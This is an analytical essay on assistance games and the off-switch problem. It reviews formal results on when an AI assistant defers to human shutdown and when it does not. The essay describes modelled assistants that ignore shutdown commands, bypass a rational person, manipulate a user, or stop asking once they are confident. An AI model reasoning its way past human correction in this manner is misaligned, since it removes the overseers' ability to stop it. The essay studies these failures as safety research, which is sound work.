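Passing a robustness test proves less than Levins's slogan suggests. Houkes and colleagues explain that when a set of models agree on a result, a researcher can conclude that the result is true of the world only if she has reason to believe that the set contains a correct model. The models must also be independent, or they may agree because they share an error. This is a serious problem for assistance games, because in most of them the assistant updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule using a correct model of the human. Even if deferring to the human were beneficial in twenty such games, that would not show that it is beneficial when the assistant's model of the human is wrong.

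Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticise robustness analysis as a non-empirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. Michael Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that a robust theorem does have some confirmation without direct evidence, once it is clear what the theorem is. The theorem is that a certain structure will produce a certain result, other things being equal, which leaves open whether the structure exists anywhere. For the off-switch game, the corresponding claim would be that an assistant has a reason to wait if the person's decision carries information the assistant lacks. That is much easier to defend than the claim that real assistants will wait for real people.

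### Core and auxiliary assumptions

Proponents of assistance games are often defending a line of research that they expect to outlast any particular theorem. In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which he edited with Musgrave, the philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the standard account of how this can be rational. He describes a research programme as having a hard core, which its members decline to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they revise when something goes wrong.

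The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out that the core of Newton's theory, his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, does not by itself predict what will appear in the night sky. A prediction also needs assumptions about where the planets are, how heavy they are and how fast they move. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. This broke his third law, under which the planet also pulls on the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, which did not yet attract one another, replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning and finally let the planets attract each other. Lakatos argues that Newton must have known his early versions were false. On this view, a model is something researchers know they will have to replace, and "one even knows, more or less, how".

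Russell's three principles are a natural candidate for the core of assistance games. The rational person, the fixed θ and the single round would then be auxiliary assumptions, and Russell's list of ways to elaborate the basic model is a plan for replacing some of them. The human model is harder to classify, because researchers can swap one model for another, but a machine can't apply the principle that behaviour is evidence of preferences without some model connecting the two. An objection to Boltzmann rationality therefore challenges only an auxiliary assumption. An argument that nobody could ever specify a good enough human model would challenge the core, or at least the hope of building anything on it.

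Lakatos set limits on how far a theory could be patched. He called a research programme progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true, as when Halley's comet returned where and when Newton's theory predicted. A programme is degenerating if its new versions only explain away failures after the event, as he thought Marxism's did. In research on assistants, the counterpart of a successful prediction might be a guarantee that holds under more realistic assumptions about people, or an assistant that succeeds at tasks where earlier ones failed. It would be a bad sign if researchers kept adding conditions that rescued the old theorem without extending it to more people.

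An assistant acts on its assumptions about people, so false ones can do damage before they are replaced. This is a limit of the comparison with Newton, whose false models did no damage while he was replacing them, because a planet's orbit doesn't depend on what an astronomer assumes about it.

### Flint and Shah on people as agents

This difference was at issue in Rohin Shah's 2020 exchange with Alex Flint, who had just attended the annual workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). In *Our take on CHAI’s research agenda in under 1500 words*, Flint agrees with proponents that CIRL is only one approach to one kind of assistance game. He objects, in a four-step argument, to something the wider programme retains.

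1. Assistance games drop the assumption that somebody can specify the whole objective in advance, but they still treat the person and the machine as agents, which have objectives and act on them.
2. People are only approximately agents. The description is compact and useful at one level of detail, and it fails at a finer one.
3. Machines are only approximately agents too. A machine with a detailed enough model of the world will eventually discover its own hardware, and will have to reason about a system whose behaviour it can predict, namely itself.
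4. If designers rely on the agent assumption "with no line of retreat", the machine is likely to misbehave once its models of the world conflict with it.

Shah's main reply is to the last step. He says that all models are wrong, and he expects some misspecification in any system anyone builds. Before he worries about a particular case, he wants to hear exactly how the machine will misbehave. Flint calls this a "very fair request" and says he hopes to write more about it.

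Shah agrees that a strict agent assumption seems bad, because it makes changes in people's preferences hard to represent. A designer could handle such changes with a more expressive notion of preference, so that the machine learns, for instance, that Alice prefers sweet things in one decade and healthy things in the next. But Shah doubts that such complicated rules would carry over to new situations. This would be a poor repair by Lakatos's standard, because it would fit the model to Alice's past without helping the assistant serve her in the decade after that.

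Flint and Shah also disagree about whether it is possible to help something that is not an agent. Flint asks what it would mean to assist a rainforest. Its plants and animals compete and share no objective, yet clearing its trees plainly damages it. Shah answers that "help" means something only if one can see the rainforest as pursuing a goal. Flint then asks about a country, an amoeba and a tree. Shah loosens his condition in response, requiring only that one can see the thing as an optimizing system, a term from another of Flint's essays for something that tends towards certain states even when disturbed. A tree that takes in water and produces seeds would qualify.

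Shah concludes that the dependence on agents comes from the current mathematical formalization, and he would not be surprised if researchers could generalize the work to optimizing systems. Flint finds this plausible and very encouraging. In Musgrave's terms, Shah treats the agent assumption as heuristic. Neither Shah nor Flint had the more general theory, so the strength of this defence depends on whether someone produces it.

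Flint responds to "all models are wrong" by arguing that researchers use the agent model to understand the machine they are building, and the machine also uses it to understand people. Researchers can revise their version when they need to, but the machine can revise its version only if the researchers have worked out how to make it revisable in the machine's algorithms.

Suppose that in the office-supplies game the person's θ is 0.9, but she has run out of wire for paperclips, so she makes two staples. A researcher watching her would notice the empty spool and disregard the staples. An assistant whose human model does not allow for shortages infers that she prefers staples and makes ninety more. The resulting 92 staples are worth 9.2 to her. If the assistant had ignored her behaviour and made fifty of each, the total would have been worth 50.2.

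A false assumption can simplify a proof without being a belief the assistant acts on. A researcher may assume a rational person to keep a proof manageable and then build an assistant that expects mistakes, in which case the assumption limits only what the researcher has proved. In an optimal CIRL pair, however, the assistant interprets each of the person's actions by assuming she is playing her part in the best joint strategy, so the assumption that simplifies the proof also guides what the assistant does.

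Researchers could still correct the assistant from outside by retraining or replacing it, but only if the assistant lets them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to study whether it would. Researchers can therefore replace an assumption in a deployed assistant only if the assistant lets them correct it while it is still acting on that assumption. Newton never faced this problem, which is the main reason "we will relax it later" is a weaker defence in AI safety than in astronomy.

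Shah agrees that the critique is correct if the plan is to literally run an optimal pair of CIRL strategies, but he does not see why it would apply to what he calls the "default" intelligent AI system. He argues that such a system should not find it very hard to add some value and avoid massive harm, even though people are not clear-cut agents, and that the difficulty is motivating it to help. Flint has conceded that CIRL is not the whole programme, that critics ought to describe the failures they expect, and that the approach may extend beyond agents. He still thinks it more plausible to look for a way to help living things without using agent models at all, though he admits that he does not know how.

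Shah's distinction defends the research programme, but it also limits how far the programme can rely on its theorems. The results about CIRL concern assistants that solve the game as written. If nobody should build such an assistant, the results do not directly cover any assistant that people should build, and the evidence that a "default" system is safe must come from elsewhere.

### The cost of a false assurance

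Shah expects critics to show that a false assumption will do harm. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, gives a reason to put the burden of proof on those who rely on the assumption instead. Worley expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to bring either a huge benefit or an existential catastrophe, with little in between. Researchers who reject a safety method that would have worked lose some time, but trusting one that does not work may lead to catastrophe. Worley therefore argues that they should prefer to err by rejecting too many methods, and that one way to do so is to make as few assumptions as possible.

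Part of the case for relying on fewer assumptions is probability. Worley favours a method whose success depends on four variables over one that depends on five, all else being equal. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight assumptions behind CIRL and the off-switch game had an independent 90% chance of being close enough to the truth. The chance that all eight held would be about 43%, compared with about 66% for a result that needed only four. Real assumptions are not independent, since someone who misjudges her own preferences will probably also act on them badly, but a long list of conditions is still a reason for caution.

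The two standards suit different decisions. Researchers choosing what to study can reasonably follow Shah, because if a model turns out to be misleading, they lose a few years and may learn why it failed. Worley's concern applies to a company that wants to release a powerful assistant relying on a theorem. The company should have to show that the theorem's assumptions hold, or that their failure would be harmless. Worley applies the policy to research programmes too, arguing that people may pursue one that unexpectedly fails. But most of that danger comes from trusting the programme's results too early, not from working on it.

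Shah remarks that every system will be misspecified, which limits what we can demand on the basis of such an argument. Worley agrees that some assumptions are unavoidable, since nobody can know anything reliably without already knowing something reliably, and proposes choosing the ones that would do the least damage if they were false. But Worley departs from this rule when considering whether an AGI will have a mind. Worley finds it safer to assume that it will not, because methods that work on its algorithms and behaviour should work either way, but still recommends assuming that it will, because those methods seem unlikely to succeed at all.

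The number of false assumptions is also a poor measure of the danger, because different assumptions cause different errors. An assistant that wrongly assumes giving feedback takes no effort may pester the person with questions, while one that wrongly assumes it has understood her may stop asking. A designer would sensibly accept several assumptions of the first kind to avoid one of the second.

The alternatives to assistance games also make assumptions. Flint describes a machine with a fixed objective as a special case of an assistance game, in which the machine receives at the start all the information it will ever get about what the person wants. Its prior, in effect, puts all the probability on a single θ. An assistant with a broad prior assumes far less about the person's preferences, but unlike the machine with a fixed objective, it has to assume something about how her behaviour reveals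 them. The assistant is safer only if errors in its human model do less harm than errors in a hand-written objective.

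## Why the off-switch result needs a competent person and an uncertain assistant

In the off-switch game, the assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate how much better the assistant expects to do by waiting than by taking the better of the other two options. The difference depends on how unsure the assistant is and how often the person is right, so the calculation shows how much of the result remains without the assumption that the person is rational.

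### What waiting is worth

Let U be the value of the action to the person, with 0 for switching off, and let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U under the assistant's beliefs. Waiting is worth E[π(U)U], because the action then goes ahead only if she allows it. The assistant's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and its best alternative:

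Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the assistant waits. If Δ is negative, it acts without asking when E[U] is above zero and switches itself off when E[U] is below zero.

If the assistant expects the action to be good, its alternative to waiting is to act. Acting and waiting lead to different results only when the person presses the switch, so Δ is the harm she prevents by stopping bad actions minus the benefit she loses by stopping good ones. A rational person never stops a good action, so she loses no benefit. If the assistant expects the action to be bad, its alternative is to switch off, and a rational person improves on that by allowing the action when it is good. With a rational person, Δ is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad (Theorem 1 of the paper).

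*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. An assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure she wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant's greater confidence reduces the advantage of asking from 8 to 0.5 but does not eliminate it.

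Theorem 1 requires very little of the assistant's prior. Even if the designer had badly misjudged Alice's taste in hotels, the assistant would still ask, as long as it gave some probability to her liking the booking and some to her disliking it.

An assistant that is certain of U has no such incentive. If U is zero or more, Δ = −U(1 − π(U)), and if U is negative, Δ = Uπ(U). (The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round.) Neither can exceed zero. With a rational person both are zero, so the assistant is indifferent between waiting and doing what it already thinks best, but with anyone who might get this decision wrong, it prefers not to wait (Corollary 1). This result requires certainty about the action's value, not just about the person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an assistant with perfect knowledge of a person's preferences could still lack some fact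 about the world and choose something she knows to be disastrous.

### How many mistakes the assistant tolerates

A small example shows how the person's mistakes and the assistant's confidence combine. Suppose an action is worth +u with probability p, where p is at least one half, and −u otherwise. The person misjudges the action with probability e, whether it is good or bad.

- Acting at once is worth pu − (1 − p)u, which is (2p − 1)u.
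- If the assistant waits, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is worth p(1 − e)u − (1 − p)eu, which is (p − e)u.
- The difference is Δ = (1 − p − e)u.

The assistant therefore waits only when the person's error rate, e, is below 1 − p, the assistant's own chance of being wrong. In the table, u is 100 and the person errs 10% of the time.

| Assistant's confidence, p | Highest error rate it tolerates | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Δ |
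|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| 80% | 20% | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| 90% | 10% | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 90 | 85 | −5 |
| 99% | 1% | 98 | 89 | −9 |

The person is equally competent in every row, but once the assistant is more than 90% sure, her mistakes do more harm than her corrections do good.

Sometimes an assistant should not defer to the person it serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely, and the toddler could hardly recognize a fault in its driving or respond sensibly to one, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They add that the argument rests on the child's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. An unconditional guarantee of deference would therefore be a bad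 specification, at least for an assistant whose users include toddlers.

But p and e are the assistant's own estimates. An assistant that overrates itself or underrates the person will treat a competent adult as the car treats the toddler, and it will be acting correctly given its estimates. Milli and colleagues show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a wrong model of people's preferences or behaviour can produce this kind of overconfidence.

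Designers could try to prevent it by making the assistant less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where a designer builds an assistant for an unknown customer. The customer gives the assistant a noisy indication of what she wants, and the designer can make the assistant trust it less than it deserves. This strengthens the incentive to wait, but the assistant produces the most value when its uncertainty is exactly what the evidence supports. The loss is steeper when the assistant has more actions to choose among. In the example above, an assistant that ought to be 95% sure but behaves as if it were 60% sure will wait, and the person who errs 10% of the time gets 85 instead of 90. That loss may be worth accepting for safety, but it gives a company selling assistants a reason not to design them this way.

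### The two terms of Theorem 2

The paper's own treatment of human error assumes a noisily rational person and an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Theorem 2 then splits the incentive to wait into two terms:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

C is the event that the person overrides the assistant's best guess, by stopping an action it expects to be good or allowing one it expects to be bad. The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the assistant would expect to lose from these overrides if they were unrelated to the action's value. The other term is what it gains because the overrides do depend on that value. π′(U) is the slope of π, or how much more likely the person becomes to allow an action as it gets slightly better. The gain is large when the assistant is very unsure of the action's value and the person's decisions are sensitive to it.

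The formula follows from an identity for normal distributions, E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)]. Setting f = π gives the value of waiting, μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. If μ is positive, acting is worth μ. Subtracting that from the value of waiting leaves σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), which is the theorem's formula because 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she presses the switch.

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) found that the assistant waits for the person only if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the assistant's normally distributed belief about the action's value, and β measures how noisy the person's choices are. The threshold follows from comparing the assistant's odds with the person's. If μ is positive, then for any positive x the assistant thinks the action is exp(2μx/σ²) times as likely to be worth +x as −x. The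 person is exp(x/β) times as likely to judge an action of that size correctly as to misjudge it. Her odds are better than the assistant's when 1/β is greater than 2μ/σ², which rearranges to their threshold.

The rule from the two-outcome example therefore holds exactly in the original model too. With σ and β both at 1, the assistant stops waiting once μ passes 0.5. At that point, it has a 31% chance of being wrong about whether the action is good, the same as the person's chance of making the wrong decision about it.

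### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose normal beliefs to simplify the analysis, and real beliefs and mistakes need not follow these patterns. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief and any pattern of error. They prove that the assistant's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the person judges correctly in each of those two cases. Two of their printed formulas contain slips, but the proof of the main theorem gives the right comparison. Waiting is better than acting when

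P(bad) × P(she stops it, if bad) × average harm > P(good) × P(she stops it, if good) × average benefit.

The simple rule about error rates fails when the possible gain and loss differ in size. Suppose an action has a 95% chance of being worth 10 and a 5% chance of being worth −100. If the gain and loss were equal, an assistant this confident would wait only for a person who errs less than 5% of the time. Here it waits for anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time, because preventing one loss of 100 makes up for ten mistaken refusals.

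The hotel example is lopsided in the other direction. When the range is −10 to 90, the bookings Alice would like are worth 45 on average and the ones she would dislike only −5. Neth calculates that an assistant that is 90% sure she would like the booking stops asking once more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading. High stakes therefore favour deference only if the assistant recognises that a disaster is possible. If it overlooks that possibility, it will stop asking at a low error rate, as it does in the hotel example.

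Wängberg and colleagues model mistakes by treating an irrational person as someone who sometimes maximizes the opposite of her utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this artificial. It is harmless with only two options, since anyone who doesn't pick the better one picks the worse one, but it would be a strange way to describe someone choosing among many. Benavoli and colleagues also object that the assistant in this model never learns what the person prefers.

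In their version, the person first sends the assistant a list of her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The assistant uses the list to estimate her utility function and how uncertain that estimate is. Then it decides whether to make a new recipe, stick to her usual one or ask her. Their main result has four cases.

| | Assistant certain of her utility | Assistant uncertain |
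|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Asking is never worse than the alternatives | Asking is always best |
| Person who makes mistakes | Asking is never best | Asking is best if her corrections outweigh her mistakes |

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant used one of four methods to learn a person's utility from thirty of her noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate never asked her. Assistants using the other three methods, which tracked uncertainty, all sometimes asked, and their results were similar. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not estimate preferences with models that give only point predictions, as standard neural networks do. The simulation illustrates the proof more than it adds to it, because an assistant with a single estimate is in effect certain and so can't gain by asking a person who makes mistakes.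 Tracking uncertainty doesn't guarantee that an assistant will ask, either.

The assistant's incentive to defer depends on the kind of mistakes the person makes as well as the number. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who cannot tell two options apart when they are nearly equal in value but always recognizes a larger difference. Even an assistant that is certain of her utility then loses nothing by asking her about options that differ widely in value. Rare mistakes on important decisions weaken the incentive to defer more than frequent mistakes on trivial ones.

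Some choices that look like mistakes are not. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies people who care about several things that they cannot combine into a single score. In one example, an option scores 9.47 on one measure and 3.05 on another, while a second option scores 9.10 and 8.88, so neither is better on both. A person who has to pick one anyway may pick differently on different days, and an assistant that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the variation as noise.

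Suppose the person never makes a real mistake but flips a coin on one question in five because neither option is better. The assistant will count about half of those answers as errors and put her error rate at 10%. In the two-outcome game, it will then stop asking her once it is more than 90% sure of the answer. The proposed remedy is to let people say that they cannot choose, but developers who train language models on people's preferences between pairs of responses usually require a choice.

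In a further variation, Agrawal and colleagues describe two assistants that each control an advertising campaign, and one manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, 40% to one and 60% to the other. Each assistant expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and the manager's β is 1. Either assistant on its own would wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48. When both are present, the only pair of fixed choices that neither assistant would want to change alone is for both to launch without asking. An assistant that waits gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. This does not happen when the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values, but Agrawal and colleagues report that it does under many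 other ways of combining them.

The trade-off between the assistant's uncertainty and the person's errors does well on Levins's test of robustness, since it appears with two-outcome beliefs, normal beliefs, arbitrary beliefs and beliefs learned from a list of choices. The unconditional guarantee fails the test, because if there is any chance that the person will misjudge an action, an assistant that is confident enough about that action will go ahead without her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025) that the guarantee can fail even with a perfectly rational person when she and the assistant have different information.

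In their second paper, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of value from finishing a task can outweigh it. This could provide an unconditional guarantee, because the assistant would obey even without uncertainty, since its designers ranked obedience first. But unless the designers also specified whose instructions count, the assistant would shut down for the toddler too.

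### What the theorem assumes about the assistant

The off-switch paper compares its theorem to the general result that someone facing a decision never expects to do worse by first learning something relevant for free. Neth points out that the standard proof of this result, which I. J. Good published in 1967, requires the decision-maker to maximize expected utility and to be certain that she will update her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

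AI systems may neither maximize expected utility nor update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Many people give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes and may want assistants that do the same. Designers may also want assistants that can cope without precise probabilities. Both kinds of decision-maker sometimes refuse free information, for instance because it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also NP-hard, as Gregory Cooper showed in 1990, which makes it at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem. An advanced assistant would probably realize that its own updating could go wrong. According to Neth, any chance of this, however small, makes it rational to reject free information in some situation.

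How much this matters depends on what happens after the person answers. If her decision takes effect automatically and she never errs, the assistant gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is not. Deferring to her is then at least as good as either alternative in every case, so an assistant need not maximize expected utility or update correctly to prefer it. Neth's doubts about updating apply when the assistant hears the person's answer and then makes its own decision. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that the argument depends on this reading of the game.

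An ideal Bayesian assistant never does worse by hearing a person's answer before deciding, but it may have no reason to follow that answer. Suppose that 2% of Alice's answers about the hotel are misleading. Leaving the decision to her is worth about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said.

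Alice's answers can mislead even if she is rational. A faulty microphone could turn a yes into a no, or she could be lying, deceiving herself or bargaining. Neth doubts that anyone would want to do important work with an assistant designed to take every answer at face value. Because it would never suspect people of insincerity, it would do badly at many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

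Neth accepts that an assistant with a reasonable prior ought not to follow an answer it has good reason to distrust. But an assistant with a strange prior reasons in the same way and may go badly wrong. Designers made the assistant uncertain because they could not write down the right reward function. If its deference depends on its prior, they have to get the prior right instead, and Neth presumes that this is just as hard.

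This objection is more serious than the existence of an error threshold, because it removes the main advantage of Theorem 1, which was that it held for almost any prior. "Just as hard" may be too strong, though. In the two-outcome game, the designers only need an assistant that is no more confident than the person is reliable, and a rough prior could achieve that without their knowing what she wants. Neth would reply that a rough prior is not good enough where actions are irreversible. One of the paper's cases, also from *Human Compatible*, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An assistant that nearly always defers could still carry out that plan without asking.

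### From the off switch to CIRL

The off-switch game is only one small assistance game. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study a wider class of shutdown problems, in which the assistant first does something that may influence the person and then decides how to respond to her request. They call an assistant shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for her, judged on the information she has. They prove that an assistant which solves CIRL will be shutdown aligned if four conditions hold:

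1. What the assistant has observed tells it the person's values with certainty.
2. The assistant's decision settles whether it shuts down.
3. The person never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. The assistant knows everything about the situation that the person has observed.

Certainty is on this list, even though it removed the assistant's reason to wait in the off-switch game, because a shutdown-aligned assistant need not be obedient. If it knows what the person wants, it can stop at the right moment without being told. One of Carey and Everitt's examples is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. Because it has worked out how the manipulation changed her request, it still shuts down when she would really want it to. The chatbot is shutdown aligned, but she doesn't control it, and it would fail her if she simply wanted to be obeyed.

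Another theorem by Carey and Everitt gives conditions under which a shutdown-aligned assistant must also let the person make an informed request and then follow it. One condition is that the assistant remains uncertain about her values. This makes it hard to satisfy both theorems at once, because an assistant that knows her values will shut down at the right time but has no need to listen to her.

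The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an assistant that violates one of them may still shut down when it should. To show that CIRL can go wrong, Carey and Everitt construct a case in which a person prefers one of three options. An assistant that leaves her alone and does what she says has an expected score of 2/3. A CIRL assistant manipulates her instead, because it expects to score more by working out how the manipulation distorted her request and correcting for it. If the distortion is not the one the assistant expected, it scores −2/3, which is worse than the 0 it would get by shutting down, while the obedient assistant still scores 2/3.

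## Repeated play, costly feedback and unequal information

The off-switch results apply to an assistant that asks a person a single question, without burdening her, and that knows nothing she doesn't. In practice, an assistant does many tasks for the same person, takes up her time with questions and often sees things she cannot. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions while still giving the assistant and the person the same reward, so when deference fails in their games, the cause is not a conflict of interest.

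### A hundred rounds instead of one

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the off-switch game over many rounds. In each round the assistant can act, do nothing, shut itself off for good, or propose an action and hear the person's answer. It can also propose a plan for several rounds that specifies how it will respond to each of her answers. Treating a whole plan as one large action turns the game back into a one-round game. In this version, the person can tell the assistant to shut off, but the assistant decides whether to comply.

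Their main example has 100 rounds and two possible actions, a bad one worth −5 to the person each time and a good one worth 2. The assistant knows neither value. In the first round it proposes the bad action, and the person, who is perfectly rational, tells it to shut off. The assistant correctly infers that the action is bad. It would gain nothing by staying on if the game ended there, but 99 rounds remain and it has learned nothing about the other action. If it does nothing for the rest of the first round, proposes the other action in the second and gets her approval, it can repeat that action until the end, for a total of 198. Even if it saw only a 1% chance of approval, staying on would be worth about 2, against 0 for shutting down, so it stays on despite her instruction.

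The person loses nothing by this disobedience. She had only two replies, so she had to use "shut off" to mean both "don't do that" and "stop altogether". Freedman and Gleave fix the game by adding a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the assistant on. A rational person who would like the other action now tells the assistant to wait. If she tells it to shut off, it can infer that nothing else it might do is worth anything to her, and it has no reason to stay on.

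The repair works, but it requires more of the person than the original theorem did. She has to know the value of everything the assistant might do in the remaining rounds, and she must never confuse the two replies. Suppose she judges every action correctly but says "shut off" 1% of the time when she means "wait", and the assistant at first thinks the second action is equally likely to be good (worth 2 a round) or bad. When it hears "shut off", it still thinks there is about a 1% chance that the second action is good and she misspoke. Staying on to ask is again worth about 2, so it ignores her. A long game therefore tolerates much less human error than a single round, because the assistant has a great deal to gain if the command was a slip and nothing to lose by checking.

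### Long plans and costly questions

Longer games also make mistakes more likely. Freedman and Gleave argue that people find it much harder to evaluate a long plan with many conditions than a single action, so they should make more errors as plans get longer. Suppose a person judges one step correctly 99% of the time, and misjudges a twenty-step plan if she misjudges any of its steps. She will be wrong about the plan about 18% of the time. If the possible gain and loss are equal, an assistant that is 90% sure of its proposal would defer to her about the step but not about the plan.

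One workaround is for the person to approve only plans in which the assistant asks her about one small action at a time. She can quickly check that a plan has this form, and each action should be easy to judge. A commenter on the post doubted that people can safely judge small actions. If an assistant asked permission to send particular bits over an internet connection, a person less capable than the assistant could approve each one without understanding their combined effect. One of the post's authors shared the concern and added that nobody knows how to choose the right scale. The CIRL paper treats making paperclips as a single action, but a researcher could just as well choose bending one piece of wire or building a paperclip factory.

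Asking about every step also takes up the person's time, which lowers the reward she and the assistant share. In the hotel example, asking Alice gained 8 when the assistant was 60% sure she would want the room, but only 0.5 when it was 90% sure. If reading the question lowers the reward by 1, the assistant should ask in the first case and book without asking in the second. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless.

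The one-round game does not distinguish asking permission from obeying a command. When questions are costly, an assistant may skip the question and still stop when the person tells it to. Freedman and Gleave leave open whether such an assistant is corrigible. No small repair will make an optimal assistant ask when the cost of asking exceeds the value of the answer, and few people would want it to. People would still want to be able to interrupt an assistant that has not asked them anything. The one-round game cannot show whether an assistant would allow this, because the person gets a move only if the assistant gives her one.

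Freedman and Gleave conclude that strict corrigibility is fragile, because small, reasonable changes to the game broke it and further small changes restored it. They therefore caution researchers against expecting a proof about an abstract game to carry over to a real system. They also conclude that the failures were mostly mild. The assistants that broke the rule typically paused, sought more information or acted cautiously, and were unlikely to carry out the proposal that had made the person tell them to shut off. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and studying how much safety an approximate version provides.

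The case that the guarantees are fragile is strong, since one counterexample is enough to show that a guarantee does not extend to a new game. The evidence that the failures are mild is weaker. An assistant that stays on to ask about its other action is being cautious, but one that overrides a shutdown command because it thinks the person has made a mistake may carry out the plan she rejected. In the comments, one author claimed only that cautious failures may form a class worth studying, not that optimal assistants often fail this way.

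### A rational person who is not deferred to

The partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues keeps the single round, the free feedback and the rational person, but lets each player see only part of the situation. In their first example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Both players know what each outcome is worth, and not running the code is worth 0.

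| | Legacy code, for 1.0 | Modern code, for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff of this policy over all four cases is 1.

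The assistant gets a better result by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the code is modern, the person refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that no other pair of policies does better. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person, and in a quarter of cases it runs code she would have stopped if she had known what it was.

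If the assistant in this example can tell her which kind of code it has, she decides correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2, and the assistant has no reason to act alone. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. The same is true if the person already knows everything the assistant knows.

Giving her only part of the information she lacks can make things worse. In a second example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

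| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the person can see only the first digit of her version number. The assistant then does best by always asking. She refuses if the digit is 1 and agrees if it is 2, which gives an average payoff of 1.

Now suppose she can see the whole number. If the assistant still always asked, she would agree on versions 1.1 and 2.0, and the average would rise to about 1.17. It would rise further, to about 1.33, if the assistant ran type A code without asking and asked only about type B. She would then know from being asked that the code was type B, and since she can now tell 1.0 from 1.1, she could refuse exactly when running it would do harm. Having more information therefore gets her more value, even though she makes fewer of the decisions.

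Garber and colleagues show that an assistant may also defer less when it knows less, or when it can send more messages but still cannot tell the person everything. In the longer version of their paper, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), they construct games in which one extra message takes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking. The effect of better information also appears when the person ignores what being asked might tell her. For such a person, extra information can lower the average payoff.

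In all these games with a fully rational person, she does at least as well on average when the assistant bypasses her as she would if it always asked. Garber and colleagues still see a reason to worry, because the payoff in the model may represent only what she acts to maximize and leave out other things she cares about. They also do not know how often cases like theirs arise outside constructed examples. The repair, having the assistant tell her everything it knows, is doubtful too. The shutdown problem is most serious for systems that observe far more than a person can, and such a system could not tell her all of it in a form she could absorb.

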